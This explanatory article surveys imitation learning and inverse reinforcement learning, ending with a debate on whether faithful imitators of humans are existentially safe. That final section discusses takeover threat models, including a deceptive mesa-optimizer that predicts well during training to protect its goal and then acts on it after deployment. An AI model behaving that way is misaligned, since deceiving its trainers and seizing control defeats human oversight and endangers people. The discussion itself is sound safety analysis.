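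*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* objects that the tasks differed only in where the goal was. The transformer could do well by returning to the place where an earlier attempt earned a reward, and wandering if none had. No square in Dark Room is more than eight moves from the middle, so after finding the goal once by chance, a transformer following this rule can return to it with moves to spare. The comparison with expert play is also weaker than it looks, because experts always reach the goal, so their records contain no examples of what to do when no reward comes. A more convincing test would be to have a transformer trained on Dark Room learn a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

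Learning faster than the original algorithm doesn't prove that the transformer copied the ability to learn, either. Suppose you watch a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game, then beat it yourself on your second try. Byrnes points out that you have learned the opponent's weak spot, not necessarily how to learn. Laskin and colleagues trained the original algorithm on each task until it converged, so the histories already contained expert play. Byrnes suggests ending the recordings long before that point. If the transformer still improved past everything in its training data, it would have copied the learning itself. He found no such result in the papers he looked at on this method.

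One experiment by Laskin and colleagues is harder to dismiss. It used a game with ten slot machines, and the expert was an algorithm called UCB, which plays the machine with the highest average payout so far plus a bonus for machines it has seldom tried. The better machines were nearly always odd-numbered in training and nearly always even-numbered in the test, but the transformer still did almost as well as UCB. Favoring odd-numbered machines would have failed, so the transformer must have learned to respond to the payouts.

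UCB, however, needs only two running totals per machine, or 20 numbers in all, which a transformer can recompute from its input on every pass. A deep Q-network has to keep track of a great many interdependent weights. The algorithm distillation results are therefore compatible with Byrnes's argument, because they show that imitation can copy a learning rule that is simple enough to recompute each time.

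### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes illustrates his wider view of language models with a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a model's training data. After training, they put linear algebra textbooks into its prompt and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, even with the notes of the 19th-century mathematicians who invented the subject.

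His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A reader can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A student who spends months on the books changes the connections in her brain, and can then read sentences she couldn't understand before. Sending her finished notes back to her earlier self wouldn't save much of that time. The model, by contrast, has to work through the whole chain of concepts within its layers every time it produces a token.

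Critics reply that a good enough explanation might reduce the number of intermediate steps a learner needs, and that much valuable research, including AI research, requires few concepts that are missing from the training data.

Byrnes says that nobody has run the experiment, and a failure would be hard to interpret. Removing everything that depends on linear algebra from the training data would take out most of modern physics, statistics and computing, which might make the model worse at reasoning in general. A fair test would need a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the same textbooks. If the second copy could answer the questions and the first couldn't, changing the weights must have made the difference. If both failed, the cause could be the gaps in their earlier training.

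### New concepts and the proofs of late 2026

The argument about imitation doesn't depend on this prediction, because a frozen model might be unable to reproduce years of an expert's learning and still invent a useful concept in an afternoon. But Byrnes also holds that language models are good at using concepts from their training data and bad at inventing new concepts or using new ones fluently. In March 2026 he could cite apparent agreement among mathematicians that the models had produced no useful new conceptual frameworks.

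Much stronger evidence came that autumn. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November, Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different, which settles an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

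These proofs can't test the claim about imitation, because the models probably didn't learn by imitation alone. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* doesn't explain how the company trained its model. According to The Decoder, an earlier OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems was a general-purpose reasoning system built with reinforcement learning. Its successors were probably trained with reinforcement learning too.

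The proofs do bear on the prediction about concepts, but their difficulty alone doesn't test it, since a very hard proof may combine existing ideas. One of the October papers shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a strip where nobody had been able to rule them out. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) call the result unprecedented but quote an assessment of its originality as "nothing much". The October paper itself describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

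The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks different. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on a standard approximation is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told her husband that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing information, so that checking a few places can detect errors. She didn't recognize either of the two codes that specialists normally use, and called the construction recursive and alien.

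A model that could only rearrange familiar concepts shouldn't have produced this proof, so it counts heavily against the strongest version of Byrnes's prediction. The model also apparently had little time for extended learning. OpenAI says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between 1 and 20 million tokens. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If the weights stayed fixed during each attempt, as is usual, the model found and used the new code with only its activations and its own writing.

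Byrnes discounted earlier successes in mathematics because the models relied on a proof checker to tell them whether they were right, while human mathematicians managed for centuries without one. In at least one case, however, the checking came afterward. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), its agents took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and putting the proof into Lean, a proof checker, took another 17 hours. A checker may still have supplied rewards during training.

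Outsiders also can't be sure which ideas were new to the model. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had used OpenAI's software to work on related problems, asked whether the company had trained the model on his sessions and says he got no answer. For the October results, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs. One of that month's papers, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. Human mathematicians also build on earlier results, but the published record doesn't show whether the model drew on its own discoveries unaided or people supplied them.

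Moshkovitz's attempt to read the Unique Games paper comes closest to the linear algebra experiment. She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to understand it. She asked Astra, a publicly available OpenAI model, what the new code's test guarantees, and it gave reasonable answers by combining statements from all over the paper. The code was almost certainly not in Astra's training data, yet Astra could work with the concept from its prompt. But its training had covered the surrounding field, so it had only one unfamiliar construction to understand. Linear algebra would have required it to learn dozens of concepts, most of which can't be understood without the earlier ones.

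## Inferring the expert's goal instead of copying the actions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses demonstrations to infer the expert's goal, expressed as a reward that would explain the expert's behavior. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the learner to earn that reward. The learner doesn't have to act as the expert did, so it can practice its own ways of recovering from mistakes and reach the same goal by other means. In some cases the learner has outperformed the expert.

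### Which rewards explain the behavior

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Let $V(s)$ be the total future reward the expert can expect from state $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. If the reward depends only on the state, an action matters only through where it leads. The expert's policy is then optimal exactly when, for every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

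$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi^\star(s))\,V(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

In words, the expert's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as any other action would.

Suppose an office worker can be in her office or in the kitchen, and each minute she can stay or switch. She always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Let the rewards per minute be $R_O$ in the office and $R_K$ in the kitchen. Then $V(K)=R_K/(1-\gamma)$ and $V(O)=R_O+\gamma V(K)$, and the condition $V(K)\ge V(O)$ simplifies to

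$$R_K\ge R_O.$$

Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the office therefore explain her behavior, but rewards of 100 and 99 explain it equally well. Rewards of 0 and 0 also explain it, because every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this rule assigns a reward of 1 to the kitchen and 0 to the office. The rule is only a heuristic, because the worker's actions don't show that her preference is that strong.

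### Matching average features

A learner can do as well as the expert without finding the right reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi(s)$ of known features, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. A policy's *feature expectations* are its expected discounted totals of each feature:

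$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right].$$

The policy's expected total reward is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, their rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the true weights are. The algorithm searches for such a policy:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature expectations.
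2. Find the weights for which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

The learner then picks one of these policies at random at the start of each rollout, in proportions that bring its average features as close as possible to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the search always ends, after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features $k$. They also proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's reward if the number of demonstrations is at least

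$$\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

This guarantee is very conservative. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\delta=0.05$, it requires about 19,000 demonstrations to come within 10% of the maximum reward. In a highway simulator with 15 features, Abbeel and Ng used one two-minute demonstration for each of five driving styles. The table shows four of these styles.

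| Driving style | Expert's time in collision | Learner's time in collision | Inferred weight on collisions | Inferred weight on the middle lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 | 0.008 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 | 0.049 |
| Drive beside the road, return to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 | −0.067 |
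| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 | 0.813 |

The last two drivers spent the same amount of time in collisions, but the inferred weights suggest that only the first of the two wanted to crash. Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory makes guarantees only about the behavior, not the weights. A person also looked at the results of the 30 rounds and chose one policy for each style.

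A reward can be much simpler than the policy it produces. In another test, an expert moved around a grid of 16,384 squares, where the reward depended only on which of 64 regions the agent was in. The learner had to estimate 64 weights instead of an action for every square, and it came close to the expert's performance after far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions.

The guarantee covers only rewards built from the chosen features. Suppose an expert passes a tree in the middle of the track equally often on the left and on the right, and the only feature is the sideways distance from the middle, negative on the left. The expert's average is zero. A learner that drives straight into the tree also averages zero, so it matches the expert exactly on this feature.

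### Allowing for an expert who makes mistakes

Real experts aren't perfectly consistent, and often no sensible reward makes everything they did optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the expert as someone who usually chooses better paths but sometimes worse ones. Many distributions over paths match the expert's average features. They choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as random as possible and so assumes no further preferences. When actions have predictable results, this gives each path $\tau$ the probability

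$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{R(\tau')}},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the path's total reward. Training raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than in the model's own paths, and lowers the weight of any that is less common.

How often the expert makes a choice now shows how strongly the expert prefers it. If a driver has two routes and takes the highway on 90% of trips, the highway's reward is higher than the other route's by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If the driver takes it on 99% of trips, the difference is about 4.6. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, because it predicts that the driver takes each route half the time. The researchers used the method to learn route preferences from more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

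### Adversarial imitation

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because many of its algorithms solve a complete reinforcement learning problem every time they adjust the reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced a method that skips the separate step of inferring a reward.

Ho and Ermon's argument uses the *occupancy measure* $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. No two policies share the same occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon proved that if the reward can be any function, then inferring it by the maximum-entropy method and training a learner on it produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The procedure therefore matches the expert's occupancy measure indirectly, and an algorithm can instead aim for that match directly.

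An exact match would be a bad target with limited data, since the learner would have to avoid every situation missing from the recordings. Their method, GAIL, instead has its classifier $D$ estimate the probability that a state and action came from the learner rather than the expert. In the notation of *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, and leaving out the term that encourages varied actions, GAIL solves

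$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big].$$

The learner acts for a while, the classifier trains on the new rollouts and the expert's recordings, and then a reinforcement learning step updates the policy to lower $\log D$. This cycle repeats many times.

Suppose the learner spends 5% of its time drifting along the edge of the road and the expert 0.1%. An ideal classifier assigns these moments a 0.98 probability of coming from the learner, so the learner's penalty per step is 0.67 higher there than in a situation both meet equally often. This encourages the learner to move away from the edge, although hardly any recordings show how.

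Abbeel and Ng's algorithm already contained something similar. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that the algorithm's "reward" works as a classifier, since each round finds weights that distinguish the expert from every policy produced so far. Those weights need not describe anything the expert wants.

### Why errors need not compound

Practice lets the learner see where its own actions lead. *Of Moments and Matching* compares the guarantees of different kinds of imitation. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the remaining mismatch per decision, and $u$ is again the largest loss in performance that one wrong action can cause if the expert then takes over.

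| What training compares | Practice in the environment | Expert on call | Worst-case shortfall, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the expert's recorded states (behavior cloning) | No | No | $T^2\varepsilon$ |
| Rewards over complete rollouts (GAIL and related methods) | Yes | No | $T\varepsilon$ |
| Actions in the learner's own states (DAgger and related methods) | Yes | Yes | $uT\varepsilon$ |

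The bound in the middle row follows almost directly from the definition. If the learner's average reward per step is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for every candidate reward, and the true reward is among the candidates, then their total rewards over $T$ steps differ by at most $T\varepsilon$.

The rows measure $\varepsilon$ differently, so they don't show that the same error does less harm when the learner practices. Suppose a learner riding a bicycle falls at the first of 1,000 decisions on one ride in ten. Measured on the expert's rides, $\varepsilon$ is only 0.0001. Measured on the learner's own rides, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, because the learner spends a tenth of the time on the ground. Both bounds come to 100 lost steps, but training on the learner's own rides provides an error signal a thousand times larger. *Of Moments and Matching* accordingly describes matching rewards as a harder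 problem with a stronger guarantee.

To infer the expert's goal, the learner has to practice, either in a simulator that behaves like the real environment or in the real one, where mistakes are hard to allow if the learner is driving a car. Without practice, inferring the goal loses its advantage, since errors still grow exponentially when actions are continuous and the learner has only recordings. Practice also adds little when the learner can represent the expert's behavior and has plenty of demonstrations, because behavior cloning then avoids compounding errors.

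### Reaching the same goal another way

GAIL doesn't solve the problem of unreproducible skills, because it still rewards the learner for resembling the expert. In the block-stacking example, this favors the robot that always fails. The learner has to maximize a reward that doesn't depend on resembling the expert, such as one for finishing the stack.

A reward of this kind can also work in new places. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that chose its footsteps by maximizing a reward learned from an expert's demonstrations. A recorded series of footsteps wouldn't work on different ground, but the reward for each kind of foothold still applies, so the robot could plan steps on terrain it hadn't seen.

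How useful an inferred reward is to the learner depends on what it assigns value to. In the game of Poisoned Doors, the expert knows which unlocked door hides the big prize, so it never enters the code for the locked one. If the engineer assumes that the expert wants points, and the learner is told how many points each door can give, the learner can work out that entering the code is its best option without knowing where the prize is. If the learner instead infers a separate value for each door, the demonstrations show only that the locked door is worth less than the prize, not how much less.

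### A helicopter that outflew its pilot

Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, taught a computer to fly a remote-controlled helicopter through aerobatic maneuvers. They inferred the flight path an expert pilot was trying to follow, then used a reward that penalized the computer for leaving it. A flight path is a narrower kind of goal than a general reward, but they inferred it by the same reasoning, that the demonstrations are evidence of an intention the pilot carried out imperfectly.

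Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, give the full procedure. Twenty minutes of varied flying provide a rough model of how the helicopter responds to its controls. The pilot then flies a maneuver about ten times, and the engineers keep the best five or so. The algorithm treats each recording as a flawed version of one hidden path:

$$y_j=z_{\tau_j}+\delta_j+\omega_j.$$

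Here $y_j$ is the recorded state at moment $j$, and $z_{\tau_j}$ is the matching point on the intended path. The algorithm must find this match because the pilot flies at a slightly different speed each time. The term $\delta_j$ is a slow drift in position, and $\omega_j$ is random error. The intended path must also fit a model of the helicopter's motion. A plain average of the recordings can be physically impossible to fly, and it mixes different moments of the maneuver.

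One test was the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail toward the ground, like an upside-down pendulum. Attempts to fly it along a hand-designed path had failed repeatedly, but the inferred path worked on the first attempt, and the computer flew the maneuver much better than the pilot had in the demonstrations. In rolls on the spot, the helicopter's position varied with a standard deviation of about 2.3 meters, compared with 4.6 meters for the best earlier computer control, which used a hand-designed path. During a complete airshow, the helicopter was typically 3.29 meters from the intended path on the first flight and 1.75 meters after the engineers used its own flights to improve the model. Abbeel and colleagues later had it perform "chaos", often considered the hardest maneuver, although it had only observed the pilot doing flips.

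The improvement depended on a good model of the pilot's mistakes. If errors are independent, averaging five attempts cuts the typical error by more than half, but averaging doesn't remove an error the pilot makes every time. Drift was partly this kind of error, since the drift at one moment resembles the drift at the next, and Coates and colleagues had to model it separately. They also specified in the algorithm that flips, rolls and tic-tocs should stay in one place, because the recordings alone couldn't have shown whether the pilot meant to drift.

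### Many goals, the same behavior

Some of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found is harmless. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does adding a bonus of the form

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. With no discounting, this might pay the office worker 5 points for entering the kitchen and charge her 5 for leaving. The bonuses cancel over any round trip, so they can't make a pointless trip worthwhile.

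Other ambiguity becomes a problem when circumstances change. The worker may go to the kitchen for the coffee, the view or a colleague's company. Each reason explains her behavior equally well while all three are in the kitchen. If the company moves the coffee machine to the hallway, a robot that has inferred the wrong reason could take her to the wrong place.

Watching her after the move would settle the matter. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed this more generally for experts who choose somewhat randomly, as in the maximum-entropy model. Observing such an expert pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. The result holds only if the expert's goal stays the same and the model of how the expert chooses is correct.

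When a learner can't get more observations, it can still consider several explanations for the expert's actions. Ramachandran and Amir combine prior knowledge with those actions to assign each possible reward a probability. A robot using this method still wouldn't know whether the worker wants coffee or company, but it would represent that uncertainty and could check before acting.

### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

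To infer a reward, an algorithm needs a *behavioral model*, a rule for how goals turn into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine what happens when that rule is wrong. They study three common models: an expert who always acts optimally, one whose behavior is as random as the maximum-entropy principle allows, and one who picks better actions with exponentially higher probability. For each, they derive exactly which rewards are consistent with the expert's behavior and which departures from the model still allow a sound inference.

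The effect of misjudging how the expert behaves depends on the kind of mistake. If an observer believes that the expert chooses twice as randomly as they really do, the observer will infer differences in reward that are twice as large as the true ones. This mistake does no harm, because the best action stays the same.

Now suppose the expert can have 1 point immediately or 3 points two steps later, and each step of delay halves a reward's value to them. The later reward is worth 0.75 to them, so they take the single point. An observer who assumes that value falls by only 10% per step will conclude that the later reward is at most 1.23 points, when it is actually 3. More observations of the same choice would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

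Skalse and Abate think it is unrealistic to remove every such error, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because the relation between what people want and what they do is too complicated for any simple model. The remaining errors may not matter if the aim is only to imitate, since a wrong reward can still produce the right behavior, but they do matter if the aim is to learn a person's actual preferences.

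Better models of human error do help. Skalse and Abate cite methods that allow for people's impatience or attitude to risk. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but less wrong models caused smaller ones. Researchers can also learn the behavioral model from data. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this by learning the model and the reward in two separate steps, and ran into serious practical difficulties.

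### Simplicity does not separate goals from mistakes

Learning the goal and the behavioral model together, from behavior alone, can't work without further assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the person's complete policy $\pi$ has to find a pair with

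$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Any reward can satisfy this equation with a suitable planner. Consider a mediocre chess player, whose moves have at least these explanations:

- The player wants to win and makes ordinary human mistakes.
- The player wants to lose and is systematically wrong about how to do it.
- The player wants nothing and makes these moves out of habit.
- The player wants to make exactly these moves and does so perfectly.

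All four predict the same moves in every position, so watching more games, or games under different rules, wouldn't tell them apart.

Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation in such cases. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any program for the sensible explanation determines the player's moves. A few extra lines can turn it into a program for the habit explanation by treating those moves as a habit and setting the reward to zero. The shortest habit program is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest sensible one. A few lines can also turn "wants to win" into "wants to lose" by reversing both the reward and the planner.

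This proves that the absurd explanations are about as simple as any. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the sensible explanation is much longer, because it has to specify what counts as a mistake. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include the size of every such bias. The argument is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture, because nobody can measure the length of the sensible explanation until it has been written down.

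The proof is less decisive about the reversed goal than about the habit. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, an explanation ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times likelier. Simplicity might therefore favor "wants to win." But this would depend on the programming language used to measure their length, and the player's behavior doesn't show which language is right.

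### The easy problem

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion informally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an AI that has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and that must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this version of the problem easy because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considers it far from solved.

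The difficulty comes from wanting the AI to do better than the person. A perfectly accurate model of someone's behavior reproduces their mistakes, so the AI also needs a model of those mistakes to determine which parts of the behavior to drop. Machine learning normally selects the model that predicts best, but the competing explanations all predict the behavior equally well, so this can't be used to choose between them. Finding out what the brain is optimizing isn't enough either, since the most likely principled answer is reproductive success, which isn't what people want help with.

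Christiano accepts that the approach works in narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. Flying the helicopter fits this description, and driving from one place to another may too, but Christiano doubts that designing a city or running a company does.

One reply is to ask people what they want. Suppose a smoker lights a cigarette nine times out of ten when offered one. Under the maximum-entropy model, she prefers smoking by 2.2 units. If she says that she is trying to quit, the AI learns something that her other behavior didn't reveal. But in the easy problem, the table already contains her answer to every question, and the AI still can't tell what she wants. Her answer helps only if the AI assumes that what she says deserves more weight than what she does. That assumption is sensible in her case, but the data don't supply it. Mindermann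 and Armstrong add that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions *normative* because they define what counts as a goal or a mistake. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person went wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few such assumptions, together with plenty of data, will be enough. Language models might supply some, because their training text is full of human judgments about other people's motives and errors, but using those judgments would still mean deciding to trust them.

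### Where the method is in use

Inverse reinforcement learning has done best where the possible goals are few and practice is easy, as in route planning, where a program can try out routes on a map without anyone driving them. A 2024 version of the maximum-entropy method improved the accuracy of Google Maps' routes in cities around the world, with gains ranging from 3% in Sydney to 43% in Kyoto.

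Inverse reinforcement learning remained a minority method in robotics and language modeling in 2026. New robot systems mostly started from behavior cloning, then added either human corrections or reinforcement learning with a reward specified by engineers. Wulfmeier and colleagues tried inverse reinforcement learning for fine-tuning language models in 2024, but supervised fine-tuning was still the usual first step. Developers who wanted a model to learn a reward from people typically asked them to compare pairs of answers instead of inferring their preferences from how they write.

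## Would a faithful copy of a human be safe?

Christiano's copycat seems never to do anything its user wouldn't do, unlike an AI that pursues an inferred goal. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) bases an argument about human extinction on this idea.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did would accept human extinction.
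2. An imitator that took control of humanity and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor copy of any human, and easy to tell from one.
3. An advanced imitator will probably copy humans well.

An advanced imitator therefore probably won't cause extinction in this way. The conclusion doesn't rule out fraud, accidents or other harm short of extinction. It also doesn't apply to all AI, since Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning agents that plan far ahead a serious danger.

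Commenting on Grilo (2024), a forum post that shared an early version of the paper, Matthew Barnett disputed the first premise. He argued that nobody has controlled humanity because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. Grilo replied that rich people have little reason to take risks for more, and that a good copy would share this attitude. Barnett agreed about the risks, but said he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take 10 trillion dollars without other people's consent. He also thought imitators would probably be safe, but only because he doubted they would be very powerful. Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, pointed out that some extremists do want mass death, so a copy's safety depends on who is being copied.

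If a copy is no more capable than a person, the conclusion still holds given Barnett's objection, but for a different reason. However, developers could run thousands of copies at once, each faster than a human. No human has ever been in that position, so history is weak evidence about what such copies would do.

### How good the copy must be

Even a very good copy can differ from its human in ways that tests miss. Suppose a copy behaves exactly like its human except in one situation in a million, where it does something the human would never do. A judge who compares the two in 10,000 randomly chosen situations has a 99% chance of seeing no difference. If developers use the copy for a billion decisions, it will make about a thousand that the human would never make.

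Behavior cloning minimizes the expert-first KL divergence, which hardly penalizes these departures. If the human never takes a certain action and the copy takes it 1% of the time, that divergence is only 0.01, while the learner-first divergence is infinite.

Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't settle whether a faithful copy would be safe either. It limits the learner's loss to a small share of the maximum reward, which is reassuring if the worst outcome is a lost game but not if it is extinction. It also assumes that the learner can represent the expert and that the environment stays the same. A copy with unprecedented power would face a severe covariate shift, because no demonstration shows a human with that much power.

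Most imitation failures, however, are failures of competence. The driving network ALVINN followed a ditch instead of the road, and language models make up facts when the human writers they imitate would have known the correct ones. Such mistakes can kill people if the system controls a car or a power station. But taking control of humanity would require a long series of successful actions against resistance, which random mistakes are very unlikely to produce. If a takeover needed 100 steps and each had a 50% chance of happening by accident, the chance of all 100 happening would be less than one in $10^{30}$.

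Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore still holds for most of the known ways imitation fails. The dangerous failure would be to copy people's ability to plan but get their aims wrong.

### Copying a planner

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) describes how imitating people could produce an unsafe planner. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to predict their decisions should end up with something close to their planning process, but probably not exactly the right one. The result might be a planner with different aims. Such a planner is likely to have *instrumental goals*, which help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources and freedom from interference. In a comment under the piece, Krueger traces the worry to a preference for simple explanations, which favors a planning process over a long table of situations and responses.

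In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead or wants only a limited amount of something, and the AI might learn the planning without the limit. Suppose a woman is saving for retirement and will stop at 2 million dollars, but the recordings end when she has 500,000. A planner that wants 2 million and one that wants as much as possible would make the same decisions in every recording. The version without a limit is also slightly simpler to describe.

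Cohen and Hutter reply that an AI clever enough to take over the world should also be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. If seizing control of humanity first were the best way to achieve almost anything, no human in the data would have planned optimally, even when trying very hard. The data would therefore be strong evidence against modelling people as optimal planners. A model could still treat people as human planners in most situations and as optimal ones in a few, but this would be a cumbersome explanation of the whole dataset. If a small change would improve a wrong explanation, training should make that change.

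This reply works only if the data include enough choices by people who have reached their limit to outweigh a preference for simplicity. Suppose describing the woman's limit takes 20 extra bits, so the preference favors the unlimited planner by about a million to one. If the limited planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to each choice made by someone at their limit, and the unlimited one assigns 0.1, each such choice favors the limited planner by a factor of nine. Seven of them would then outweigh the initial preference.

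The reply is therefore strongest for models that learn from many people in varied circumstances, as language models do in pretraining. It is weaker for a model that copies one expert at one task, or for limits that nobody in the data reaches. It also assumes that training finds the best explanation of the data, but a learner that cannot represent human planning may not find it.

Krueger is unsure how much the problem matters. He notes that small mistakes in copying may be harmless. For example, a planner that looks 11 years ahead instead of 10 isn't obviously dangerous. He also notes that developers could choose models that can't plan.

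### Goals inside a predictor

An imitator might also acquire aims that don't come from the people it copies. Cohen and Hutter trace one version of this idea to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Predicting people well requires choosing what to pay attention to, and part of the system might make these choices with the aim of predicting accurately. That part could then conclude that it would predict better if it controlled humanity and all its computers.

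Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would have no reason to think it could affect the outside world. Until a prediction comes out, the part's choices have affected only the computation it belongs to. A model of consequences that covers only that computation explains everything the part has observed, and is simpler than one that also covers the rest of the planet. Even if the part knew a lot about Earth, it would still have to work out how Earth would change if it chose differently.

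The better-known version involves deception. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, ask when training will produce a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned model that is itself an optimizer, and what objective it will have. Applied to imitation, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training produces a network in which one part chooses the outputs to serve a goal of its own.
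2. That part knows that it is running on a computer, that training will change its weights if it predicts badly, and that its outputs will affect the world once developers deploy it.
3. It therefore predicts people accurately throughout training, to keep its weights and its goal intact.
4. After deployment, it starts acting on its goal.

An honest imitator would give the same outputs during training, so the loss on the demonstrations can't distinguish the two.

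Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper claims only that such deception could happen, and that its examples involve reinforcement learning. The first of their two objections concerns the beliefs in step 2. They argue that a goal-directed part would emerge only because it makes the next prediction more accurate, so it would not need to model a world that continues after its weights next change.

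Second, the goal-directed part couldn't protect itself. To predict people accurately, the network must also contain something that computes what a person would do. During training, the goal-directed part's only useful job is to approve that computation's answer every time, and a constant "yes" would do this equally well. Training should therefore gradually repurpose the part's weights. The part can't prevent this, because its only real choice is whether to approve, which doesn't give it fine control over how each weight changes.

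Neither objection is conclusive. Language models are trained on many descriptions of how developers train and deploy language models, so they could learn the beliefs in step 2, though applying those beliefs to their own outputs is a further step. The second objection depends on the network's design, as Cohen and Hutter acknowledge, and is harder to make if the same weights do both jobs. The pressure might also be weak. If the part's "yes" is so firm that small changes to its weights don't alter the output, the gradient is close to zero and training barely changes them. Nobody in this exchange offers an experiment on a pure imitator, so the disagreement is about which account of training is more plausible.

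Cohen and Hutter also answer three arguments that need less space:

- Yudkowsky argues that a system able to simulate human planning could plan for itself, but they reply that computing a plan doesn't carry it out.
- The writer Gwern Branwen imagines an imitator that takes itself for the superintelligence in a story, but they reply that a human author couldn't write a takeover plan that works.
- Christiano suggests that a predictor might suspect intelligent beings of broadcasting its data in order to slip in harmful "mistakes", but they consider this hypothesis more complicated than its rivals.

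### Asking the human

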